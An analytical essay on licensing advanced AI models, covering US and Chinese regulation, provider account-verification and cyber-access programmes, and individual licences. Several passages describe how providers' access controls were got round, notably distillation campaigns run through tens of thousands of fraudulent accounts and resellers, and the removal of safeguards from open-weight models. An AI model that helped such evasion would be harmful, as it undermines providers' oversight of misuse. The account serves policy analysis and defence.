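On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a second voluntary White House agreement. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to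 have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

State laws impose duties mostly on developers as companies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

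Developers may therefore legally decline a federal review, but they have good reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department has shown that it will use export controls if it is worried about a model. This gives officials some of the influence of a licensing authority, even though they have not published criteria for what they will allow.

### China's registration of services

China has come closer to a general deployment licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. The procedure is formally a filing, but officials test the service, and in practice the provider waits for clearance before launching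 it.

A 2024 technical standard requires the provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and have people check the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Other questions test whether the model refuses when it should and answers when it should. Many of the prohibited answers concern politics, including attacks on the socialist system. A regulator can therefore use a deployment licence for censorship as easily as for safety, depending on what it tests for.

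By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 AI services, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Applications built on a model that has already passed review can use a simpler local procedure, so officials do not have to test the same model hundreds of times. A government can therefore review public AI services in large numbers, but these figures are little evidence of whether the reviews prevent serious misuse. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it.

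On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A Chinese company could therefore serve a restricted model to a customer in Brazil from computers in China without an export licence, but it would need one to install the model on computers in São Paulo.

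The American directive of June did nearly the reverse by restricting foreigners' use of models, however they reached them. The Chinese draft is easier to comply with, because a company knows where it has installed its model even if it doesn't know its users' nationalities. It also leaves the company able to cut off a foreign customer later. But it wouldn't stop a foreign criminal from misusing a Chinese model through a website.

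### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to have stronger legal powers than the June order created. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill. Under the bill, according to Baker Botts, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and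 no other agency could suspend it.

Anthropic's draft would let a model go on sale unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Strictly speaking, this is not an access licence, which would keep the model off the market until the regulator agreed. The draft protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the government has to find the danger quickly and prove it. A directive like the one of 12 June, which came without a detailed explanation, would probably have failed before a judge.

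On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. Independent testers would examine models, the government could block any it judged unsafe, and evaluators inside the companies would have access much like an employee's. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.

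The waiting period would restrict deployment inside the company, where the developer is both provider and user. Neither China's registration scheme nor a licence for public release covers internal use. Internal use matters because a company can use its strongest model in research for months before the public sees it.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. In August Sacks called pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. His remarks are quoted in a partisan article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In September he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the most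 advanced AI and could slow down themselves, in a post quoted in full in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He repeated the charge of regulatory capture against the November outline, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Sacks is right that a company needs no law to delay its own model, and Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed a stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a voluntary delay does not bind competitors, who may use the time to catch up. Sacks also relies on the threat of lawsuits to keep companies careful, but that threat works less well for a catastrophe whose cost would exceed what any company could pay.

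The evidence for capture is mixed. Anthropic's draft would exempt small developers and put most of its burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, which suggests it is not meant to keep newcomers out. It might still do so indirectly if there were too few qualified testers. Amuse on X raises the same concern about the FRONTIER Act, arguing that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay models as effectively as a ban, and adds that the bill would have a federal watchdog study the market for assessors every year. The unpublished federal framework seems more open to abuse than either bill. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

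Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban building or deploying "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The summary of their planned bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Under the ban, no one could get a licence for such a system, however good its safeguards.

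### Feasibility, concentration and the regulation of use

Many of the objections date from the 2023 debate. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law and that falling costs would soon create too many developers to police. Their example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At the rental prices they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and they expected bulk discounts to bring the cost below $1 million. In their view, a threshold that covered only the most powerful models would gain a few years at most.

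This objection is strong against licensing the development of models, its main target, but weaker against licensing a public service. A developer can train a model in secret, but a company that wants millions of customers has to advertise, take payments and keep its servers running. Anthropic shut down two models on the day it received the June directive, and China has registered hundreds of services. A criminal who runs a private copy for a few associates is much harder to find, so a deployment licence would do little to prevent that use.

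Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications relied on a few approved models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's AI might be rejected everywhere. The owners of those models would also gain influence over what people may discuss with AI and what they believe.

Much of this concentration could happen without licensing, because the best models are expensive to build. Licensing could add to it by making companies pay for testing and wait longer to earn revenue. A regulator could limit the harm by exempting less capable models, publishing its criteria and setting itself a deadline for each decision. But the exemption would help small developers only until their models became capable enough to need a licence.

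In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than its development. He wrote that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and that its developer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to cause harm. He also feared that restrictions would give only a few companies and governments full access to the most powerful models, while everyone else got limited versions.

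Events have given some support to that fear. In June 2026 about 20 organisations approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol, and others had to wait. Howard's point about general-purpose tools also explains why approval can never certify that a model is harmless. The regulator can test the model's responses to thousands of requests, but users will make millions of others.

Regulating use also has drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it can burden developers as heavily as regulating models, because customers who face complicated rules may decide not to use AI at all. And a law that punishes misuse acts after the fact, which may be too late for an attack on a power grid. But the provider of a hosted service, unlike the maker of a pen, can screen each request and cut off a customer. A deployment licence can require the provider to do both, which regulates use without the government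 having to watch every user.

### Models that nobody can recall

A provider of an open-weight model has no such control. Once people have downloaded the model, they can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, even after the developer deletes the official download page. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every request went through servers that it or its cloud partners ran.

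A licence could still require approval before the weights are published. That decision would be much more serious than approving a hosted service, because the regulator would have one chance to find a dangerous ability and would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard. After publication, it could withdraw permission only from companies that host the model for others. That might reduce casual misuse but would not stop a capable attacker with suitable chips.

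Foreign developers add to the problem, because even a compulsory American licence could not prevent a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. Under the current American framework, companies submit closed models voluntarily, and the framework disclaims any restriction on open models that are already public. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. China's draft controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

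The value of a licence on closed models therefore depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. If an open model can already do the dangerous task, as Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could with the disputed demonstration, blocking a closed model mainly inconveniences its legitimate users. If open models are a year behind, the licence gives defenders a year to fix the flaws the closed model can find, provided they are allowed to use it.

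## Licensing accounts

Under an account licence, a customer, usually an organisation, gets permission to use a powerful model, and the provider opens that model only to the customer's logins and API keys. This suits hosted models, because the provider can require an account before answering any request.

Providers already run account licensing schemes for their own reasons. These schemes are private, so a customer that one company refuses can apply to another, and usually no law stops the second company from accepting. The schemes still give a good idea of how a legal account licence would work.

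### What a provider can see and control

Providers need accounts to bill their customers. Each request comes with a login or an API key (a long password that a program sends with its requests), which identifies the customer. The provider also learns how the customer pays, how much it uses the model, at what hours and from which network addresses. Unless it has agreed not to, the provider can store the requests and the model's answers.

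The provider can also cap a customer's requests per minute, restrict which models the customer can use, cancel a single key, or suspend the whole account. It doesn't need a court order to do any of this, because the customer accepted its terms.

Few laws use these powers. The US government chose the customers for some restricted models in June 2026, but Congress has not created a standing licence for accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that month that American export controls did not cover large-scale copying of a model through fake accounts.

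Providers cannot always see who is using their models or for what purpose. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store their requests. Others buy access through a cloud company, which may leave the provider knowing little about the user or the purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives both as reasons for limiting access to its most permissive models. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data from its restricted Mythos models for 30 days by default but exempts some customers.

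### OpenAI's verification of organisations

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the first version, which gave verified organisations access to advanced models and extra features on OpenAI's developer platform. Someone at the organisation had to present a government identity document from a supported country. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations might not qualify.

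Under OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, a product may require a business check, an identity check or both. For the business check, the organisation supplies its legal name, address, official documents and a description of what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these with company or tax records and screen the applicant for other risks. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie.

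OpenAI decides which applicants to approve, and an approved customer may still need a separate review for certain models. Common reasons for rejection include blurred documents, mismatched names and a failure to meet "current eligibility requirements". OpenAI gives no further details of a particular decision, and nobody can manually override the result. A rejected customer keeps the access it already had.

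OpenAI has also tightened the limit on identity documents. One person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts. The rule no longer mentions another chance after 90 days. Even the old limit stopped some honest customers from verifying their accounts. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a business owner had used an identity document to verify a personal account and then could not verify a long-established company account. The owner was advised to find another document or wait 90 days.

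A less restrictive solution would be to keep linked records, as NIST asks identity services to do. This business owner could then have verified both accounts, while a person with 50 accounts under different names would still stand out.

OpenAI has stricter terms for organisations in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security workers. The *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* lets OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

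### Project Glasswing

Any organisation can ask OpenAI to verify it, but Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, after it had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

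Members could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

Anthropic chose organisations mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. By then the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

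Glasswing's members are now moving into the top tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a larger scheme that other organisations can apply to join. All three tiers include Mythos models and relax the safeguards that would otherwise block some security work.

| Tier | Work it allows | Limit on approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | None by default | Two days |
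| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An organisation makes one application, and on most business plans its administrators choose which employees get access. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must declare that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic also requires these customers to turn off API keys, since anyone who has a stolen key can use it. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its work areas lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

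Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose main business is not defence against attacks, or one whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, but existing Glasswing members do not need new approval for current models.

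Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access without doing anything wrong, as they did in June, when the export directive forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 offline.

### Many people behind one account

If a company builds a language-tutoring app on a provider's model and attracts 200,000 learners, the provider gains only one customer. It may be unable to tell the learners apart unless the company labels each request with a code for the end user. The same problem can arise when employees share a company account.

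An account licence for the tutoring company would therefore cover 200,000 people whom the licensing authority had never considered. The authority could require the company to check them, which would in effect create a second licensing scheme run by the company. Alternatively, the authority could limit what those people can do.

Anthropic has mostly taken the second approach with its restricted models. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can instruct the model directly. A partner can instead build a tool that runs Mythos in the background and gives the user only a particular result, such as a suggested fix for a flaw.

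Approval for a security team covers only work on its own organisation's systems. The team needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to others. In a managed service, the firm's employees operate the model and give the customer a finished report. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers run a tool but can't instruct the model or see its unedited output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

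These rules make it less important to know who the end users are. They would be useless for a general chatbot, which people use because they can write their own prompts. A list of software flaws is valuable to an attacker even in a formatted report, so someone still has to check that customers have the right to test the code they submit.

Customers can also share access without permission. OpenAI forbids organisations in its cyber programme from sharing their credentials with outsiders, or from reselling access without its written consent. If a customer breaks these rules, the provider still sees a valid login, and may notice only that the account has become busier or that its requests have changed.

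### Many accounts behind one customer

The best evidence of one customer hiding behind many accounts comes from attempts to copy Anthropic's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, allegedly for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models, but Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China and said the three had broken its terms.

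The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily reach. A limit on each account is therefore a weak defence, because someone with 20,000 accounts can make 20,000 times as many requests as someone with one.

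Much of the access came through commercial resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Thousands of Anthropic's apparent customers were therefore one reseller serving an unknown number of people. Just Security notes that closing accounts achieved little by itself because replacements appeared within hours.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single request might look like ordinary data analysis, but tens of thousands of variations spread over hundreds of accounts did not. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, and Anthropic used technical details of the requests to trace them to particular researchers. It now shares warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, which may see other parts of the same operation.

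The campaigns then grew. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* covers a letter from Anthropic to US senators and White House officials. In it, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, or about 1,160 per account.

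Anthropic published another account in September. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of a news article, the account included one Alibaba-linked operation of 151 million exchanges, five times the figure in the letter.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It can count exchanges precisely, but it has to infer that thousands of accounts belong to one operation and that a particular laboratory is behind them. Even if it has sometimes blamed the wrong laboratory, the scale of the activity suggests that the number of accounts can be a poor estimate of the number of customers.

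OpenAI's limit of one organisation per person is a direct response to this problem. Under the old 90-day limit, someone could have verified four or five organisations a year with one passport. Now, 20,000 verified accounts would require 20,000 people's documents. Such limits make a large network of accounts much more expensive, but they don't rule one out, because people can lend or sell the use of their identity, and because the limits protect only the products for which OpenAI demands verification. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, is therefore too optimistic when it says that even the 90-day limit had completely closed off the trade in bulk accounts.

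### Employers as gatekeepers

When an organisation holds the licence, it decides which of its staff may use the model. The employer is well placed to do this because it has interviewed its staff, knows what their jobs require and can remove their access on the day they leave. A government office would have to gather the same information about each person and keep it up to date.

A contract can also give the employer a reason to choose carefully who uses the system. Customers in OpenAI's cyber programme may give access only to staff with a valid need for it, and they are responsible for everything done with their credentials. Most must also compensate OpenAI if a breach of the terms leads to claims by other people, and the usual contractual limits on their liability do not apply.

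This works only if the employer is honest. A laboratory that wants to copy a rival's model may vet its researchers thoroughly and then tell them to copy it. Anthropic also relies on customers' declarations about background checks. Restricted access can leak from the provider's side too. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

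The other objection to licensing organisations is that it favours big ones, because much of the cost of an application is the same whatever the applicant's size. If an application takes $5,000 worth of work, a firm with 100 security staff spends $50 per person, while a firm with two spends $2,500.

Glasswing's early membership gave critics another reason to object. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the initial group, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that within ten days of the launch, Indian payment companies were pressing Anthropic for access so they could test their own systems. GARP, an association of risk managers, quoted a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported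 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security business.

OpenAI presented itself as the more open of the two companies. On 14 April 2026, a week after Glasswing's launch, the company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria and increasingly automatic identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Later that month Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that help with cyber defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic maintained that a slower, tightly controlled release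 was safer.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with large organisations. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, every small business that installs the update benefits without needing access to the model. But those updates don't fix software that a small business wrote itself, or a badly configured hospital network. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

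The two companies differed less in practice than in their statements. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model in April, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and the model's successor also began as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals in October. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can now qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client.

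A government that licensed accounts could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals. It could also encourage managed services, in which a clinic with no security staff, for example, could hire an approved firm to run the model for it. The clinic would not need its own licence, but it would have to pay the firm and trust it with the clinic's systems.

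## Licensing individual users

An individual licence would belong to a person, like a fishing permit, and would apply at every provider they use. If an authority withdrew it, every provider would have to refuse that person access. Currently, someone banned by one company can try another.

No country appears to require such a licence yet. Companies and governments run many checks on individuals, but most of these establish much less than a licence would need.

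### Identity, eligibility and competence

Identity means who someone is. Eligibility means belonging to a group that is allowed access, such as adults, citizens of a particular country or members of a profession. Competence means knowing how to use the system properly, which people usually show by completing training or passing an exam.

Identity, age and competence can be checked separately. A barman can see that a grey-haired stranger is old enough to drink without knowing the stranger's name. A passport shows its holder's name and age but not whether the holder can drive. A competence test still needs some identity check, because otherwise an applicant could send someone more capable to take it.

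China's real-name rules establish identity, as do the document checks that Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes require of ordinary customers. Age checks establish eligibility, as do nationality checks, which the June directive against foreign nationals would have required. Many driving licences, however, do not state nationality. The two companies' cybersecurity programmes check a person's identity first, then whether their work and purpose make them eligible.

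None of these schemes requires individuals to pass a competence test. The Red Team tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program comes closest. A company's in-house team can support its application with its members' security certifications, but it can submit published research or a redacted test report instead, and only organisations can apply.

Even a person who passed all three kinds of check might intend to do harm. A criminal-record check, which tests eligibility, covers only past conduct, and many offenders have no record.

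### The AI driver's licence

The proposed AI driver's licence would require people to take training before they use advanced AI. An international organisation such as ISO, which publishes technical standards, would decide what they had to learn. Independent organisations would run the courses and issue the licences. National governments would write the requirement into law, audit the issuers and penalise breaches.

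An applicant would study the safe and ethical use of AI for about 5 to 12 hours, probably online, and then take an exam. The fee would be low, and a government might pay it at first. One class of licence would cover every advanced system. The licence would normally be permanent, although the proposal accepts that an expiry date might be wise while AI is changing so fast. Applicants would not need a background check. Companies that deploy advanced systems would have to check that their users held a licence, and both users and companies could face penalties.

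The scheme is less like a driving licence than like the online research ethics course that the proposal also uses as a model. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, gives researchers access to patient records only after they pass that course, whereas a British driver has to pass a practical test on the road. The proposal also treats the British licence as permanent, but drivers must renew it at 70 and every three years after that.

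More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion took the course, they would spend 5 to 12 billion hours on it, or roughly 3 to 7 million years of full-time work. The proposal would reduce this burden by covering only advanced systems, which it suggests defining by the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. But that category depends largely on what a system is for, so a recruiter might need a licence to use software that sorts job applications, while someone who asked a general chatbot for help with a computer virus might not. A definition based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better.

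The course would do little to stop a malicious user. A fraudster can sit through 12 hours of ethics and give the expected answers, or have an AI model take the online exam. The proposal expects the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, and sees this as an advantage because people would adopt them quickly. But unless government auditors were strict, the easiest exam would attract the most applicants, so competition among issuers could make the exam even easier.

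Training is more likely to help careless users, such as an employee who pastes patient records into a chatbot or lets an agent delete files without asking. The proposal aims to reduce both malicious use and accidents within organisations, and the course mainly addresses accidents. A licence might still deter some malicious users, because they would have to give their names and could lose their access. But an identity check and a credible threat to withdraw access would have the same effect without a course.

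The proposal also leaves out background checks, the element most relevant to malicious use. It cites evidence that checks on American gun buyers are associated with 15% fewer homicides, though this does not prove that the checks caused the difference. It rejects them for AI on the grounds that they would cost too much and delay the scheme. That decision is reasonable for a licence that a billion people might need.

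Suppose 1,000,000 people apply and 100 of them plan serious misuse. A background check might catch the 30 who have a relevant record and wrongly reject 1% of the honest applicants, or 9,999 people. The authority would then refuse 10,029 people to stop 30, and would still license the other 70. Such checks make more sense for a few thousand people who want an exceptionally dangerous capability, because officials can then look at each case properly.

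### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, is the closest working scheme to an individual licence. It gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals can apply only for Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a patch has fixed a flaw.

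OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan. They must first secure their accounts with at least two approved sign-in methods, including a physical security key. This turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message. They then verify their identity through an outside company, Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, know-your-customer checks and signals about the condition of the applicant's device as parts of this verification.

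The identity check connects a real person to the account when that person applies, and the key protects the account at each later login. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief can't copy it or trick its owner into typing it on a fake website. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to add a key, then moved the deadline to 1 October. The requirement makes an account much harder to steal, but an approved researcher can still lend the key to a friend, so account sharing remains a problem, though a smaller one.

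OpenAI judges each application by the person's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can help strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It may ask about an applicant's security skills but does not set an exam. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they must also switch on the special access before making a request. Otherwise, the ordinary safeguards apply.

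OpenAI's help pages show that applicants have little protection. The programme isn't available in every region. Support staff cannot explain or override a refusal, which is also true of OpenAI's checks on organisations. OpenAI also removed some approved individuals' access after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current rules, but did not promise to restore their access.

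### Identity checks for ordinary users

Anthropic began asking some ordinary Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine check. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards or temporary paper documents. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July set out these checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts.

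Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Anthropic the first major chatbot company to introduce such checks and said that ChatGPT did not require them. The two companies now seem to differ only in degree. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

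China has gone much further in connecting online activity to names. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires messaging and publishing services to refuse anyone who won't give their real identity. In January 2023 separate rules extended this requirement to "deep synthesis" services, which use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Most people comply by registering with a mobile number, which identifies them because Chinese phone companies must record each subscriber's identity.

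Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to get a "network number" from a state service. Websites can use it to confirm that a visitor is a real person without learning their name, but the government knows who holds each number. These rules amount to registration rather than licensing.

### Age checks

An age check can confirm that a user is eligible while revealing very little else. Claude's consumer service is only for adults, and new users must confirm they are at least 18. If Anthropic later sees signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until the user passes a check run by a company called Yoti. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti can estimate the user's age from a selfie, examine an identity document or accept proof from its own app. Yoti then deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

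OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age, the times of day the person is active and how they use the service. If it classifies someone as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, which an adult can remove by proving their age. Most adults therefore don't have to show a document, but the system has to monitor the behavior of all of them.

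New state laws will make such checks more common. California's governor signed a chatbot law known as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires several ways to check age, at least one of which must not rely on a government document (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies must delete the age data afterwards. The limits for minors will apply to any user whom the company has not confirmed to be an adult (El Cronista, *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*).

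People who do not want to prove their age can still use a more restricted chatbot. A licensing scheme could work the same way, giving unlicensed users a model with strong safeguards instead of shutting them out. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar with their most capable models.

### Access to the strongest models in December 2026

Adults can now use OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest public models without a licence. GPT-6.2 Astra has been available to paying ChatGPT customers since 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public. Users need special approval only if they want weaker safeguards or a specialised security model.

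| Model and use | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals on security work | Organisations approved for Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval for this model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with standard safeguards | The general public |
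| Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive security work | Approved organisations and individuals |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 for authorised mock attacks | Approved organisations |

Approval now restricts access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 much more than price does. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens a customer sends to the model and $40 per million it produces, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. OpenAI charges developers the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone with an ordinary developer account can afford to try.

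An independent researcher can get more access from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Anthropic offers individuals Mythos 5.2 for defensive work once they verify their identity, describe that work and accept the company's terms. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals only on certain older models, such as GPT-6 Sol, so its members get GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else.

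In OpenAI's tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default safeguards as a result and acknowledged this would block some legitimate research. Researchers who work alone cannot get the exemption from these limits that is open to equally skilled researchers with an approved employer.

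### Privacy, exclusion and the power to refuse

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a personal licence could attach a name to every question. Anthropic has Persona hold the documents and selfies from its identity checks, and says it does not use them to train models or share them for marketing. But Anthropic may have to disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand. Persona also collects facial measurements, according to Gadget Review, and people cannot change these after a leak as they could a password.

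A licensing scheme could reduce this risk by having an outside body check each user's licence and tell the provider only whether it is valid, much as Yoti does with age. Someone would still have to keep a record linking users' names to their accounts if investigators were to use it later.

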